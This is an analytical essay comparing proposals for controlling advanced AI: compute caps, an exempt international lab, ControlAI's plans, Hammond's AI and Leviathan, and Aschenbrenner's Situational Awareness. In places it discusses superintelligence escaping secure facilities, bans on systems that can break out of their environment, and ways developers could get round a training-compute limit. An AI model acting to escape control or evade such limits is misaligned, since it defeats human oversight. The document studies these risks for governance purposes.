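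The next step would be to control advanced AI chips. In 2023 almost anyone could buy them, and nobody tracked where they went. Members would keep a directory of these chips and stop exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The suggested limit was low even for 2023. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that year, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at its peak, so a thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that rate would reach $10^{24}$ operations in about a month. Miotti described the limit as "around the size of ChatGPT". Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4 at roughly twenty times the limit.

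By 2026 the leading models were much further above it. Their developers mostly do not publish training compute, so the comparison has to be indirect. A standard approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of model weights in use at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that was known for being cheap to train, used 37 billion weights at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the limit. Meta reported $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, or 38 times the limit, for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. The best models of 2026 very probably exceed the limit by a factor of a hundred or more.

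A government that adopted the 2023 figure now would roll the industry back several years. It could stop new training runs but could not recall models whose weights people have already downloaded.

Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that better algorithms might make compute a poor measure of capability. Like Yudkowsky, they would lower the limit over time. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute for the same result. To hold capability at the level that $10^{24}$ FLOP allowed in October 2023, the limit three years later would have to be

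$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{22}.$$

The same thousand chips would reach that in about 26 hours. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of computers, and the claim that the rules affect only a few giant companies would become less true each year. Developers could also train several models just below the limit and merge them, or use more computing power for each answer from a finished model, which a limit on training does not restrict.

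### The premise left undefended

The paper states that it does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce one, so it does not defend the premise that control is feasible. It offers only a possible route, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national bans that later become the basis for a treaty.

Miotti gave a more specific timetable, in which most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within twelve months of the British summit. That deadline passed in November 2024 without a treaty. He cited a poll in which 78 per cent of British respondents supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, but a monopoly would go much further than a watchdog, and the poll does not show that voters would close their own country's AI companies to create such a monopoly.

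Countries that refused to join would face export controls, sanctions and ordinary diplomacy. Unlike Yudkowsky, Miotti did not propose air strikes, which makes his plan less likely to cause a war but weaker against a state that can make its own chips, most obviously China. As China's chip industry improves, it depends less on foreign chips, so the threat of losing access to them will weaken.

Like Yudkowsky's alliance, MAGIC would have no army, so it could not stop a member as strong as the United States from leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues took encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes that worked nearly as well. Nobody had a safe substitute for large AI models in 2023, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there was little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hoped to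 find.

The paper acknowledges two other limits that make membership less attractive. Putting all research in one laboratory could slow it down, since many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. The paper suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise, though this would weaken security somewhat. Wide membership also weakens security, because each additional country brings more people who might leak or steal the work. The paper therefore proposes letting many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most sensitive research. Most members would then give up their own advanced AI and trust a laboratory they could not inspect closely, a large concession for a government that distrusts the others.

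The paper also says little about the lesser evil premise. It promises to share benefits fairly, but does not explain who would appoint MAGIC's directors, how members would vote or who could remove leaders who abused their position. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of compute as a policy tool, warned that a "CERN for AI" could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government could capture the organisation and monopolise the technology through it. CERN is a weak precedent because nobody can use a particle collider to dominate other countries. A later proposal from Forethought was modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, instead.

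### Should one laboratory be exempt?

Some supporters of a compute cap thought exempting MAGIC from it was a serious mistake. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) set out a draft treaty with the cap but no exempt laboratory, and left an international organisation for enforcement and research to later negotiations. One reader preferred this version, arguing that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that an AI that escapes control is equally dangerous whether it escapes from a company, an army or an international consortium. The reader added that if the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it is high enough that exceeding it might be fatal, MAGIC should not exceed it either. The reader also argued that a rule without exceptions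 is easier to defend in public than one that lets a supposedly more responsible group take the risk.

The best reply is that the danger depends only partly on compute. Governments must set the limit for the most careless developer, one that connects its model to the internet and rushes to release it before a competitor does. A laboratory with no competitors, strict isolation and permission to spend years on a single problem could exceed that limit somewhat at the same level of risk. Some systems may therefore be too dangerous for companies but acceptable for MAGIC. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed in 2024, allows for such systems. It would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory, and would ban AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, even at that laboratory, until adequate safeguards exist.

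This answers the dilemma in principle, but somebody has to know where the acceptable range ends. Miotti conceded that AI experts did not know how to show that a powerful system was safe. He also proposed that MAGIC set and update the threshold that only MAGIC could cross. An institution full of ambitious researchers, with governments waiting for the benefits, would be under pressure to find its own evidence convincing. A monopoly would remove competition, which is one reason laboratories take risks, but curiosity and the desire for prestige would remain.

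A different defence of the exemption shares Yudkowsky's 2022 view that restraint only delays the danger, and concludes that a carefully chosen team should build superintelligence before some rogue group does. The futurist David Wood, in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), set out this argument and rejected it as a starting point. He thought that a superintelligence might break out of even the most secure facility. He also thought that a pause could last longer than people expect, because narrow AI could improve monitoring and fewer people would want to take the risk once they understood it better. He preferred to start with a pause for all and to switch to a single global body only if the science of intelligence went well. That order seems better, because a ban can begin without evidence of safety, which the case for an exempt laboratory requires and which did not exist in 2023.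 MIRI later drafted its agreement as a ban for everyone.

### *A Narrow Path*

Miotti's own plans moved in this direction. In October 2024 he and two co-authors published *A Narrow Path* for ControlAI, the campaign group he directs. Where MAGIC started with the monopoly, the new plan starts with national laws that would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. International institutions would come next, to stop those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. Humanity would work towards powerful AI under human control only once these were in place. The plan keeps the joint laboratory, now called GUARD, in the international phase.

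The method of enforcement also changed. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called compute the best available proxy for intelligence but said that policy could not rely on it alone. *A Narrow Path* therefore adds bans on particular kinds of AI, including systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment. These bans target an intelligence explosion more directly than a compute limit does, but they are harder to define. *A Narrow Path* applies the ban on AI improving AI to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing the code by hand, and says that this leaves most software untouched. A reader pointed out that the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

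ControlAI's later brief for American policymakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, moved further from the original plan. It proposes a national agency that would license training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times MAGIC's limit, though superintelligence would remain illegal. Data centres would need a licence above $10^{17}$ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a hundred H100 chips. One legislature could pass this proposal, which avoids much of the feasibility problem, but an American regulator cannot restrain a laboratory in China.

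In the interview Miotti also answered the charge that an international body that controls what everyone may build would be authoritarian. He said that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and that people are glad of this and don't think they live under a global tyranny. The comparison supports a ban better than a monopoly, because governments keep nuclear weapons from private citizens, but several states own them and no international body does. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb three years later.

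Some recent designs try to keep the central body from becoming tyrannical by denying it final authority. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which builds on earlier plans for central control, would give both an international organisation and every participating state the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere. A state could then stop the organisation if it became oppressive, but could also stop it for selfish reasons. Hobbes would have seen this arrangement as a return to the state of nature.

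## AI and Leviathan: weak states, strong states and the narrow corridor, 2023–2025

Plans such as MAGIC depend on governments remaining strong enough to inspect data centres, punish violators and keep their treaties. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, argued that AI might leave them too weak to do so. His three-part essay *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, is mostly about how cheap and widespread AI would affect institutions. He thought that people who worried about AI focused too much on its direct effects, such as job losses or a superintelligence that escapes control. In the second part, he pointed out that "internet safety" in the early 2000s meant protection from identity theft and cybercrime, but the internet's largest effects turned out to be political, including the uprisings of the Arab Spring.

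Unlike Yudkowsky and the designers of MAGIC, Hammond appeals to Hobbes by name. He reads the case for a sovereign as an argument about the harm people do to their neighbours. As technology gives individuals more power, they have more ways to harm one another, and where the harm is large, a society usually ends up with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

### Cheap monitoring

Hammond's opening example is a pair of cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People could change their customs and give up on privacy, adapt by putting lead in their walls and underwear, or have the state ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. They could not just agree to leave the glasses alone, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Hammond therefore accepts the premise about unenforceable promises. He calls the glasses "barely a metaphor", since AI can already work out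 how people in a room are standing from the way their bodies disturb WiFi signals.

Hammond drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because it is often cheaper to employ and supervise people than to bargain with outside contractors and check their work. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A city's residents could in principle negotiate with every factory that pollutes their air, but a pollution tax costs much less to arrange. If AI makes it cheap to find partners, bargain with them and check that they keep their word, private organisations can take over some of the government's work.

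Hammond's example from before the AI boom is ride-hailing. City commissions used to license taxis because passengers could not judge a driver in advance. Then apps let passengers rate drivers and follow the route. Hammond wrote in the third part that in New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years, and private platforms took over much of the regulation. He expected AI to have the same effect on food inspection, product safety and commercial courts.

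Governments could use the same tools, but Hammond expected liberal ones to adopt them late. American agencies must work through procurement rules, judicial review and the Senate, and the Constitution limits what they may do. He gave the example of a nearly perfect AI lie detector. The Fifth Amendment would still let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of an employee's face. He concluded that AI would weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society. Once they noticed the threat to their sovereignty, they would be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion".

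A few offenders might be enough to provoke a broad expansion of security. After 19 terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States expanded airport security, border controls and surveillance. Hammond thinks it overreacted. Fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, and the security measures outlasted the fear and were extended to domestic threats. If AI makes individuals dangerous everywhere, he expects shops and parks to start screening people as airports do.

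### A forecast without a remedy

The third part of the essay extrapolates to 2045. Hammond described this scenario as the default path, in which the American government evolves "minimally or not at all", and offered it as informed speculation for scenario planning. The forecast is conditional on that lack of change, so successful reforms would make it false without refuting the reasoning behind it.

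In the scenario, AGI becomes possible by 2029. In the early 2030s AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and agencies can enforce only a small fraction of their rules. By 2040 most countries are police states or monarchies, failed states, or open societies with strong digital governments, and the strong states conquer their failed neighbours. The United States avoids being a failed state only because it contains a patchwork of well-run cities. In 2045 the engineers of a private Californian city are about to switch on a superintelligence, and no government can stop them.

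This last scene matters most for the other proposals to control AI. Hammond argues that weaker AI could wreck the institutions needed to restrain stronger AI. If he is right, anyone who wants to ban superintelligence, or confine it to one laboratory, first has to keep states working until it arrives.

His recommendations were much less detailed than his forecast. He wanted faster progress on defensive AI and some new oversight of the most advanced models, but said he was not arguing for a pause. He also thought governments should adopt AI themselves, give up functions that it makes obsolete, and negotiate a new social contract. He left the details of this "constrained AI Leviathan" to a fourth part.

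### The printing press

Hammond's "null hypothesis" was that widespread AI would be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In his account, cheap printing spread dissent in England, let people see how much their neighbours disagreed with them, and helped religious radicals find one another, until the country fell into the civil war during which Hobbes wrote *Leviathan*. The modern nation-state emerged from decades of war across Europe, so printing eventually strengthened the authority it had first weakened.

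The dates fit this story poorly. Europeans had been printing for almost two centuries when the English Civil War began in 1642. Hammond answers that the output of books only took off around then. But he dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, after the fighting had started. Historians usually date it to 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, and Parliament restored licensing in 1643. The quarrel between Crown and Parliament was under way by 1641, so the flood of pamphlets was partly a result of the crisis.

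Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, whose theory Hammond uses, also place the origins of the liberal state much earlier. According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, they trace Europe's path to the year 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman administration with the assemblies of Germanic tribes. Printing arrived more than nine centuries later, so it can only have moved countries along a path they were already on.

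AI also differs from a printing press in that it can do the work of clerks, tax inspectors and police officers. This makes the history of printing a poor guide to whether states or their challengers will benefit more from AI, though Hammond could fairly reply that it also makes AI more disruptive.

### The three Leviathans

Acemoglu and Robinson set out their theory in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). It is easiest to picture as a graph with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis. The despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, is at the upper left. The absent Leviathan is at the lower right, where society is too strong for a state to govern it. In Nick Spencer's interview *James Robinson*, Robinson gave China as an example of the despotic Leviathan, and Yemen and Lebanon as examples of the absent one. The narrow corridor runs between them,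 where a "shackled" Leviathan is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to control it.

The absent Leviathan resembles Hobbes's state of nature, and lecture slides by Acemoglu (2017), *Political Economy of Weak States*, use his word "Warre" for it. But Acemoglu and Robinson add that people without a state often keep the peace through a "cage of norms", customs that prevent violence by restricting everybody. They also disagree with Hobbes about the cure, arguing that a strong state is safe only if society keeps getting stronger too. They call this competition the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass* where the runners stay in the same place.

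*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) turned the idea into a formal model. An elite invests in state capacity, such as a tax system, while society invests in its ability to organise. Both investments are productive, but each side also uses its capacity in a contest for power, and the winner sets policy. Capacity is hard to build at first and becomes easier to build above a threshold. A side that starts far behind therefore struggles to catch up, and the side in front has less reason to keep investing. The model has three long-run outcomes, matching the three Leviathans. State capacity ends up highest in the corridor, because that is the only outcome in which competition pushes both sides to keep building.

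The model also implies that a shock that strengthens the state may lift a weak state into the corridor but push a free country out of it into despotism. If AI mainly helps governments, it could be good for Lebanon and bad for Switzerland. Predicting whether a particular country will become less free therefore takes more than a general forecast that AI will weaken or strengthen states.

Knowing where each country stands would help, but the book does not plot their positions over time. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) used four language models to score twelve countries, mostly decade by decade. The scores put most countries where the book places them. For most countries, however, changes in the state power scores from one period to the next barely correlated with an expert index, partly because the index measured only control of territory, which hardly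 changes in a stable country. Governments do not yet have a measure of how much more surveillance they can introduce before leaving the corridor.

### AGI on both sides of the corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Hammond and Séb Krier asked how AGI might push a free society out of the narrow corridor. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Bullock studies public administration, and Krier works at Google DeepMind.

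Bullock and colleagues begin with what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AGI would let them measure far more. Police now look at most camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but an AI could analyse every feed as it comes in. Officials could then punish every minor offence, including breaches of laws that legislators expected police to enforce with discretion. Human drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions. When Tesla's self-driving software learned to do the same, the American road safety regulator had the company recall it in 2022. Bullock and colleagues think most people would find this strictness draconian if it applied to human drivers.

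Despotism could also arise through the civil service. AI agents could take over work that requires judgement, becoming what the paper calls "artificial bureaucrats". Whoever controlled the software could then control an entire agency. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of loyalty to the public, but nobody knows whether an AI agent would.

The same technology could make people harder to govern. They could use it to hide behind complex financial structures and synthetic identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any regulator can follow. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race". If private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do, organisations built around AI might outcompete public agencies, and hostile groups could use it to manipulate elections or organise insurgencies. Citizens would then have less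 and less reason to regard the state as legitimate.

The proposed remedies include privacy-enhancing technologies, which let analysts answer questions without seeing the underlying personal data, and research into how AI systems reach their decisions. Human officials would stay responsible for the work of AI agents. Bullock suggested in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's summary of the paper, that an official should have to formally approve every high-stakes decision. The paper also recommends large-scale public consultation, updated antitrust law and exercises in which governments rehearse failures. More speculatively, a "digital twin" trained on a citizen's preferences might take part in politics on that citizen's behalf, though tampering with the twins could distort the result.

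These measures seem sensible, but they depend on a government that is willing to keep them. An official who has to approve hundreds of AI decisions a day will soon stop reading them. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from people mobilising to defend it, not from "clever institutional design". The paper cites research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI did most of the work, strikers would lose much of their leverage, and none of the proposed safeguards would replace it.

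### One crime wave, two exits

Suppose that criminals use AI to clone voices, invent identities and find out which houses are empty. In the simplest model of deterrence, a crime pays when

$$g > pF,$$

where $g$ is the criminal's gain, $p$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the cost of the punishment. If AI cuts $p$ from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the state has to make punishments four times as harsh to deter the same crimes, or find a way to raise $p$ again.

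If the police do neither, people who can afford protection will buy it. In Hammond's scenario, neighbourhoods buy drones and link up their doorbell cameras, which recognise known burglars by their gait. The burglars would presumably move on to poorer streets. Residents who pay for guards would then have less reason to pay taxes for the police, and the police would get weaker still, moving society out of the corridor towards the absent Leviathan.

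Alternatively, the police could run every camera through AI and link the results to payments and identity checks. Burglary would fall. But the same system could identify everyone at a demonstration and make the organisers of a campaign against it easy to find, so society would lose the means to demand limits. *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), which also starts from *Leviathan*, argues that a protecting state benefits when its citizens keep feeling threatened, because they obey in exchange for protection. Such a government might keep the cameras on after crime had fallen.

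A country could first become too weak to stay in the narrow corridor and then become despotic, since years of failed policing would make voters readier to accept total surveillance. Coming back from despotism could be harder. Robinson noted that Germany's old institutions re-emerged after Nazism, but foreign armies had destroyed the Nazi government, and a surveillance state that loses no war might last much longer.

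Hammond's defensive AI works on the other side of the inequality. A bank that can recognise a cloned voice reduces $g$ without anyone having to watch the public, which is a good reason to try defence first. Defence won't stop every crime, so the police would still need some of the new tools, perhaps with a warrant for each search of the footage and a court able to punish misuse.

### Would the state really weaken?

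Hammond's own essay contains some of the best evidence against his forecast. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. The spread of railways and telegraph lines let politicians watch distant officials more closely, and this made the bureaucracy grow. Hammond replies that AI might shrink the government's workforce even while its rules become more detailed, but a government that enforces more rules with fewer people is stronger.

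The constitutional limits also protect less than he suggests. American agencies buy location data from commercial brokers, so private surveillance can add to the state's power. Ride-hailing did not end public regulation either. In 2018 New York stopped issuing most new licences for app-based cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests why this might be common, since a challenge from society gives the elite a reason to build more state capacity. The drawback, noted in a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is that the state's power has to keep growing just for a country to stay in the corridor.

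Hammond's view that governments are slow has some support. Bullock and colleagues describe a field study in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up. The American government's inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI, but most processed data or supported human decisions. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI has a form of power that does not derive from law, and may bypass the state except when the state is a customer. But the state can also tax, regulate and requisition its suppliers, so it would still have power over them. Liberal states could plausibly be relatively weak for a few years, but the permanent decline in Hammond's scenario seems much less likely.

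### Is this an argument for concentration?

Hammond accepts, at least in part, three of the five premises: that many actors will get dangerous capabilities, that competition will spread them, and that voluntary restraint will fail. He doubts that the American government as it stands could keep control. He also rejects the claim that an unlimited authority would be the lesser evil, because a "global singleton" that keeps order through mass surveillance is one of the two outcomes he most wants to avoid. He values open-source AI as a check on monopoly by the state or a few companies, but warns its supporters that the public will demand the Leviathan they fear if dangerous capabilities spread faster than defences.

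The essay therefore defends the concentration of force that states already have, but does not support a single controller of AI. Hammond is a Hobbesian about anarchy, because he thinks a patchwork of small private jurisdictions would fight or merge until centralised states returned, but his view of the sovereign is closer to Locke's. Acemoglu takes a similar position in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He says individuals cannot protect themselves alone against much more powerful people, but denies that the state always knows best.

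The corridor gives less guidance about AI companies. Catalyst's *Book Review* of *The Narrow Corridor* criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for never properly defining society. A company with the most powerful AI is part of society when it resists the state, but it could dominate citizens as thoroughly as a state can. Strengthening society against the government might therefore mean strengthening that company. This problem returned in the 2026 debate on the monopoly on force, when the same think tank published *Before Leviathan Wakes*.

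The theory is also about the balance within a country, so it doesn't address what a free country should do if a rival state might build superintelligence first. Hammond did not rule out a large national effort. He discussed a proposal for one like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program in *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, a conversation on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

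## Situational Awareness and the case for an American-led project, June 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China did, and he predicted that the American government would take charge of the work. He also launched an investment fund based on their predictions. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that looked for ways to control AI much smarter than humans, until the company fired him that April. OpenAI said he had leaked sensitive information, while he said he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document.

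The series starts from the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimated that it grew about 100,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He thought this had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. In his view, another such increase by 2027 would plausibly produce AGI, with an intelligence explosion and superintelligence soon after.

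Two chapters draw the political conclusions, one about the contest with China and the other, *IV. The Project* (2024), about who should build superintelligence in the United States. Two of their footnotes make arguments close to Hobbes's, though Aschenbrenner doesn't name him in either chapter. In one he writes that "the government having the biggest guns was an enormous civilizational achievement", because courts and other institutions replaced medieval fights of "all against all". In the other he compares releasing all AI as open source to having no government, which he thinks is more likely to end in tyranny or destruction than in freedom. He defends the state's monopoly on force, and he thinks that force will soon depend on AI.

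### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner accepted the second form of the threat premise, in which one developer gains a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that the owner of a superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers and could use them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. He put the American-led coalition's lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, and the coalition had roughly equal numbers at best. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

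If superintelligence delivers a century of progress in a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would then match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A one-year lead would be less obviously decisive, and a lead of a few months would be worth very little. For leads that short, Aschenbrenner suggested instead that a few months in the middle of an intelligence explosion could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it, and that the better system might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before building any new weapons.

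The comparison leaves out the time it takes to produce and deploy a weapon after inventing it. By 1991 the coalition had already manufactured its guided bombs, trained people to use them, and bombed Iraqi positions for more than five weeks before the ground war began. Even if an AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, a factory would still have to build it. Aschenbrenner expected robots to build the factories, but existing industry would have to build the first robots, and he conceded that China might be better at building things. He wrote that China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States had in total. A lead in research could therefore take years to become a lead in weapons, while the other side kept working.

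Aschenbrenner argued that the advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. He wrote that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He pointed to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles.

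That is an excellent result against conventional warheads and a disastrous one against nuclear warheads. If each of $n$ missiles independently has a probability $p$ of being intercepted, the chance that none gets through is $p^n$, and

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If a defence had a 99 per cent chance of intercepting each of 300 warheads, on average three would land, and the chance of at least one landing would be 95 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 300, the defence would have to intercept each with a probability of about 99.965 per cent. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence could manage that by combining sabotage with missile defence. But the American president would have to trust a system that nobody had tried against a real nuclear attack. One reader also doubted that mouse-sized drones could carry enough battery power to do much.

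China's leaders would probably foresee the danger. If they believed that American AI would soon neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they would have a reason to attack before that happened. Aschenbrenner admitted that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", and he wanted to protect the American data centres against one. This is what Hobbes called anticipation, with the added pressure of a deadline, and it threatens the premise that control is feasible. Aschenbrenner argued that a wide enough lead would convince China that it could not win, so it would negotiate. But China might instead decide that this was its last chance to fight.

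### Why he expected treaties to fail

Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". A government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand the advantage of having it first.

Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would be unstable because a state could too easily abandon it and start a crash programme, known as "breakout", and the reward for doing so would be too great. He compared it to an agreement to have no nuclear warheads, under which the first country to cheat could dominate the rest. The cuts the United States and the Soviet Union made to their arsenals in the 1980s were much more stable, because each kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by secretly building a few more.

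This is the premise about unenforceable promises, and its strength depends on a number. Let $D$ be the time the other parties need to detect a breach and respond to it, and $L$ the lead that would be decisive. The treaty can deter cheating if

$$D < L.$$

Yearly inspections might be enough if a lead has to be two years long to be decisive, but if two months is enough, inspectors would have to be in the data centres almost all the time. Aschenbrenner's case against treaties depends on a decisive lead being a matter of months. The Gulf War comparison supports a figure in years, so his only support for the shorter figure was the more speculative argument about hacking and an intelligence explosion.

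Aschenbrenner's cost forecast also supports the case for a treaty. He expected the decisive cluster of computers to cost about a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, so satellites would almost certainly detect it. The best reply is that a country could build such a cluster openly for commercial services and then start a forbidden training run on it overnight. To prevent this, a treaty would have to control what existing data centres do as well as where they are. That would be intrusive, but Aschenbrenner gave no reason to think it impossible, and he dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words.

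### A lead to spend on safety

In Aschenbrenner's plan, a lead provides safety as well as power. He was more optimistic about alignment than Yudkowsky, but he accepted that the developer of a superintelligence might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion, or give much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead of its rival could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country only two months ahead would risk falling behind.

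Suppose that safety takes $S$ months of extra work, that the leader is $L$ months ahead, and that it refuses to let its lead fall below $m$ months. It will do the work only if

$$S \le L - m.$$

A leader that must stay at least 12 months ahead can give up a year of a 24-month lead, but none of a two-month lead.

A longer lead changes the outcome only if it leaves enough time to solve alignment and a shorter one would not. If alignment is easy, a short lead is enough. If it takes the thirty years that Yudkowsky suggested, a two-year lead ends in the same disaster as a two-month one. One long review of *Situational Awareness* made much the same objection, that the plan is fairly safe only within a narrow range of difficulty and otherwise speeds up a race for no benefit. Aschenbrenner could answer that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that an extra year might well be enough to change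 the outcome. That is a reason to want a lead if getting one has no downside, but a weaker reason to start a race for it.

The government would also have to choose to spend the time on safety, and its officials would decide how large the margin $m$ should be. The record isn't encouraging. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was well ahead. If officials raise $m$ to match their lead whenever it grows, $L - m$ never becomes positive, and safety gets no extra time however far ahead they are.

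Aschenbrenner imagined the leaders of the Project debating whether to delay the next training run by three months because of ambiguous alignment tests, when intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He offered no rule for this case and no institution with the power to require the delay. He wrote that he was not confident a government project would handle such decisions competently, only that start-ups would be worse. Later critics argued that racing defeats its own purpose.

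### Why a company could not be in charge

Aschenbrenner wrote that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, but that working at an AI company had changed his mind about this one. His first reason was that he thought no private company could stop a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing the weights of a superintelligence. He argued that the United States government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, restrict their freedom to leave and guard the data centres. He thought security alone was almost enough to justify the Project.

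The security argument in "Situational Awareness" justifies government involvement, but perhaps not a merger of the AI labs. Defence contractors already keep secrets under government rules while remaining separate companies. Putting all the work in one place also gives spies a single target, as when Klaus Fuchs passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

Aschenbrenner also worried that a chief executive with a superintelligence could overthrow the American government, and would not need the company's employees to cooperate, since AI would have replaced most of them. He asked readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal, or a nonprofit board that could seize it. He added that the special governance arrangements of AI companies had failed the first time anybody tested them. He presumably meant OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive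 in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. This argument is convincing as far as it goes. Few people would want one executive to hold that much power, and the argument does not depend on China being close behind.

He also worried about competition between American companies. They had promised to be careful, but if each feared losing to the others, they might all rush through the intelligence explosion. None could use its lead to work on safety unless its competitors slowed down too. He thought regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that in an intelligence explosion officials would have to make decisions every week with poor information, which he compared to fighting a war.

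Aschenbrenner expected the Project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the AI laboratories, the cloud companies and the government. AI researchers would not necessarily become government employees. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. This would give the companies a larger role than private companies have in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished weapon. Once the most dangerous period was over, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing drew on its work on bombers for the 707 airliner. Others later examined in detail whether merging the laboratories would improve safety.

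### The Quebec Agreement and Atoms for Peace

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead a group of allies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also wanted this when he proposed an "entente" of democracies later that year. Aschenbrenner modeled the inner alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anybody else without the other's consent. Britain would bring Google DeepMind into the new alliance, Japan and South Korea would contribute their chip industries, and the other NATO democracies would add industrial capacity. The allies would also place some check on American power.

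Other countries, including dictatorships, would get an offer modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. They would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and the alliance would promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to enforce this arrangement if necessary.

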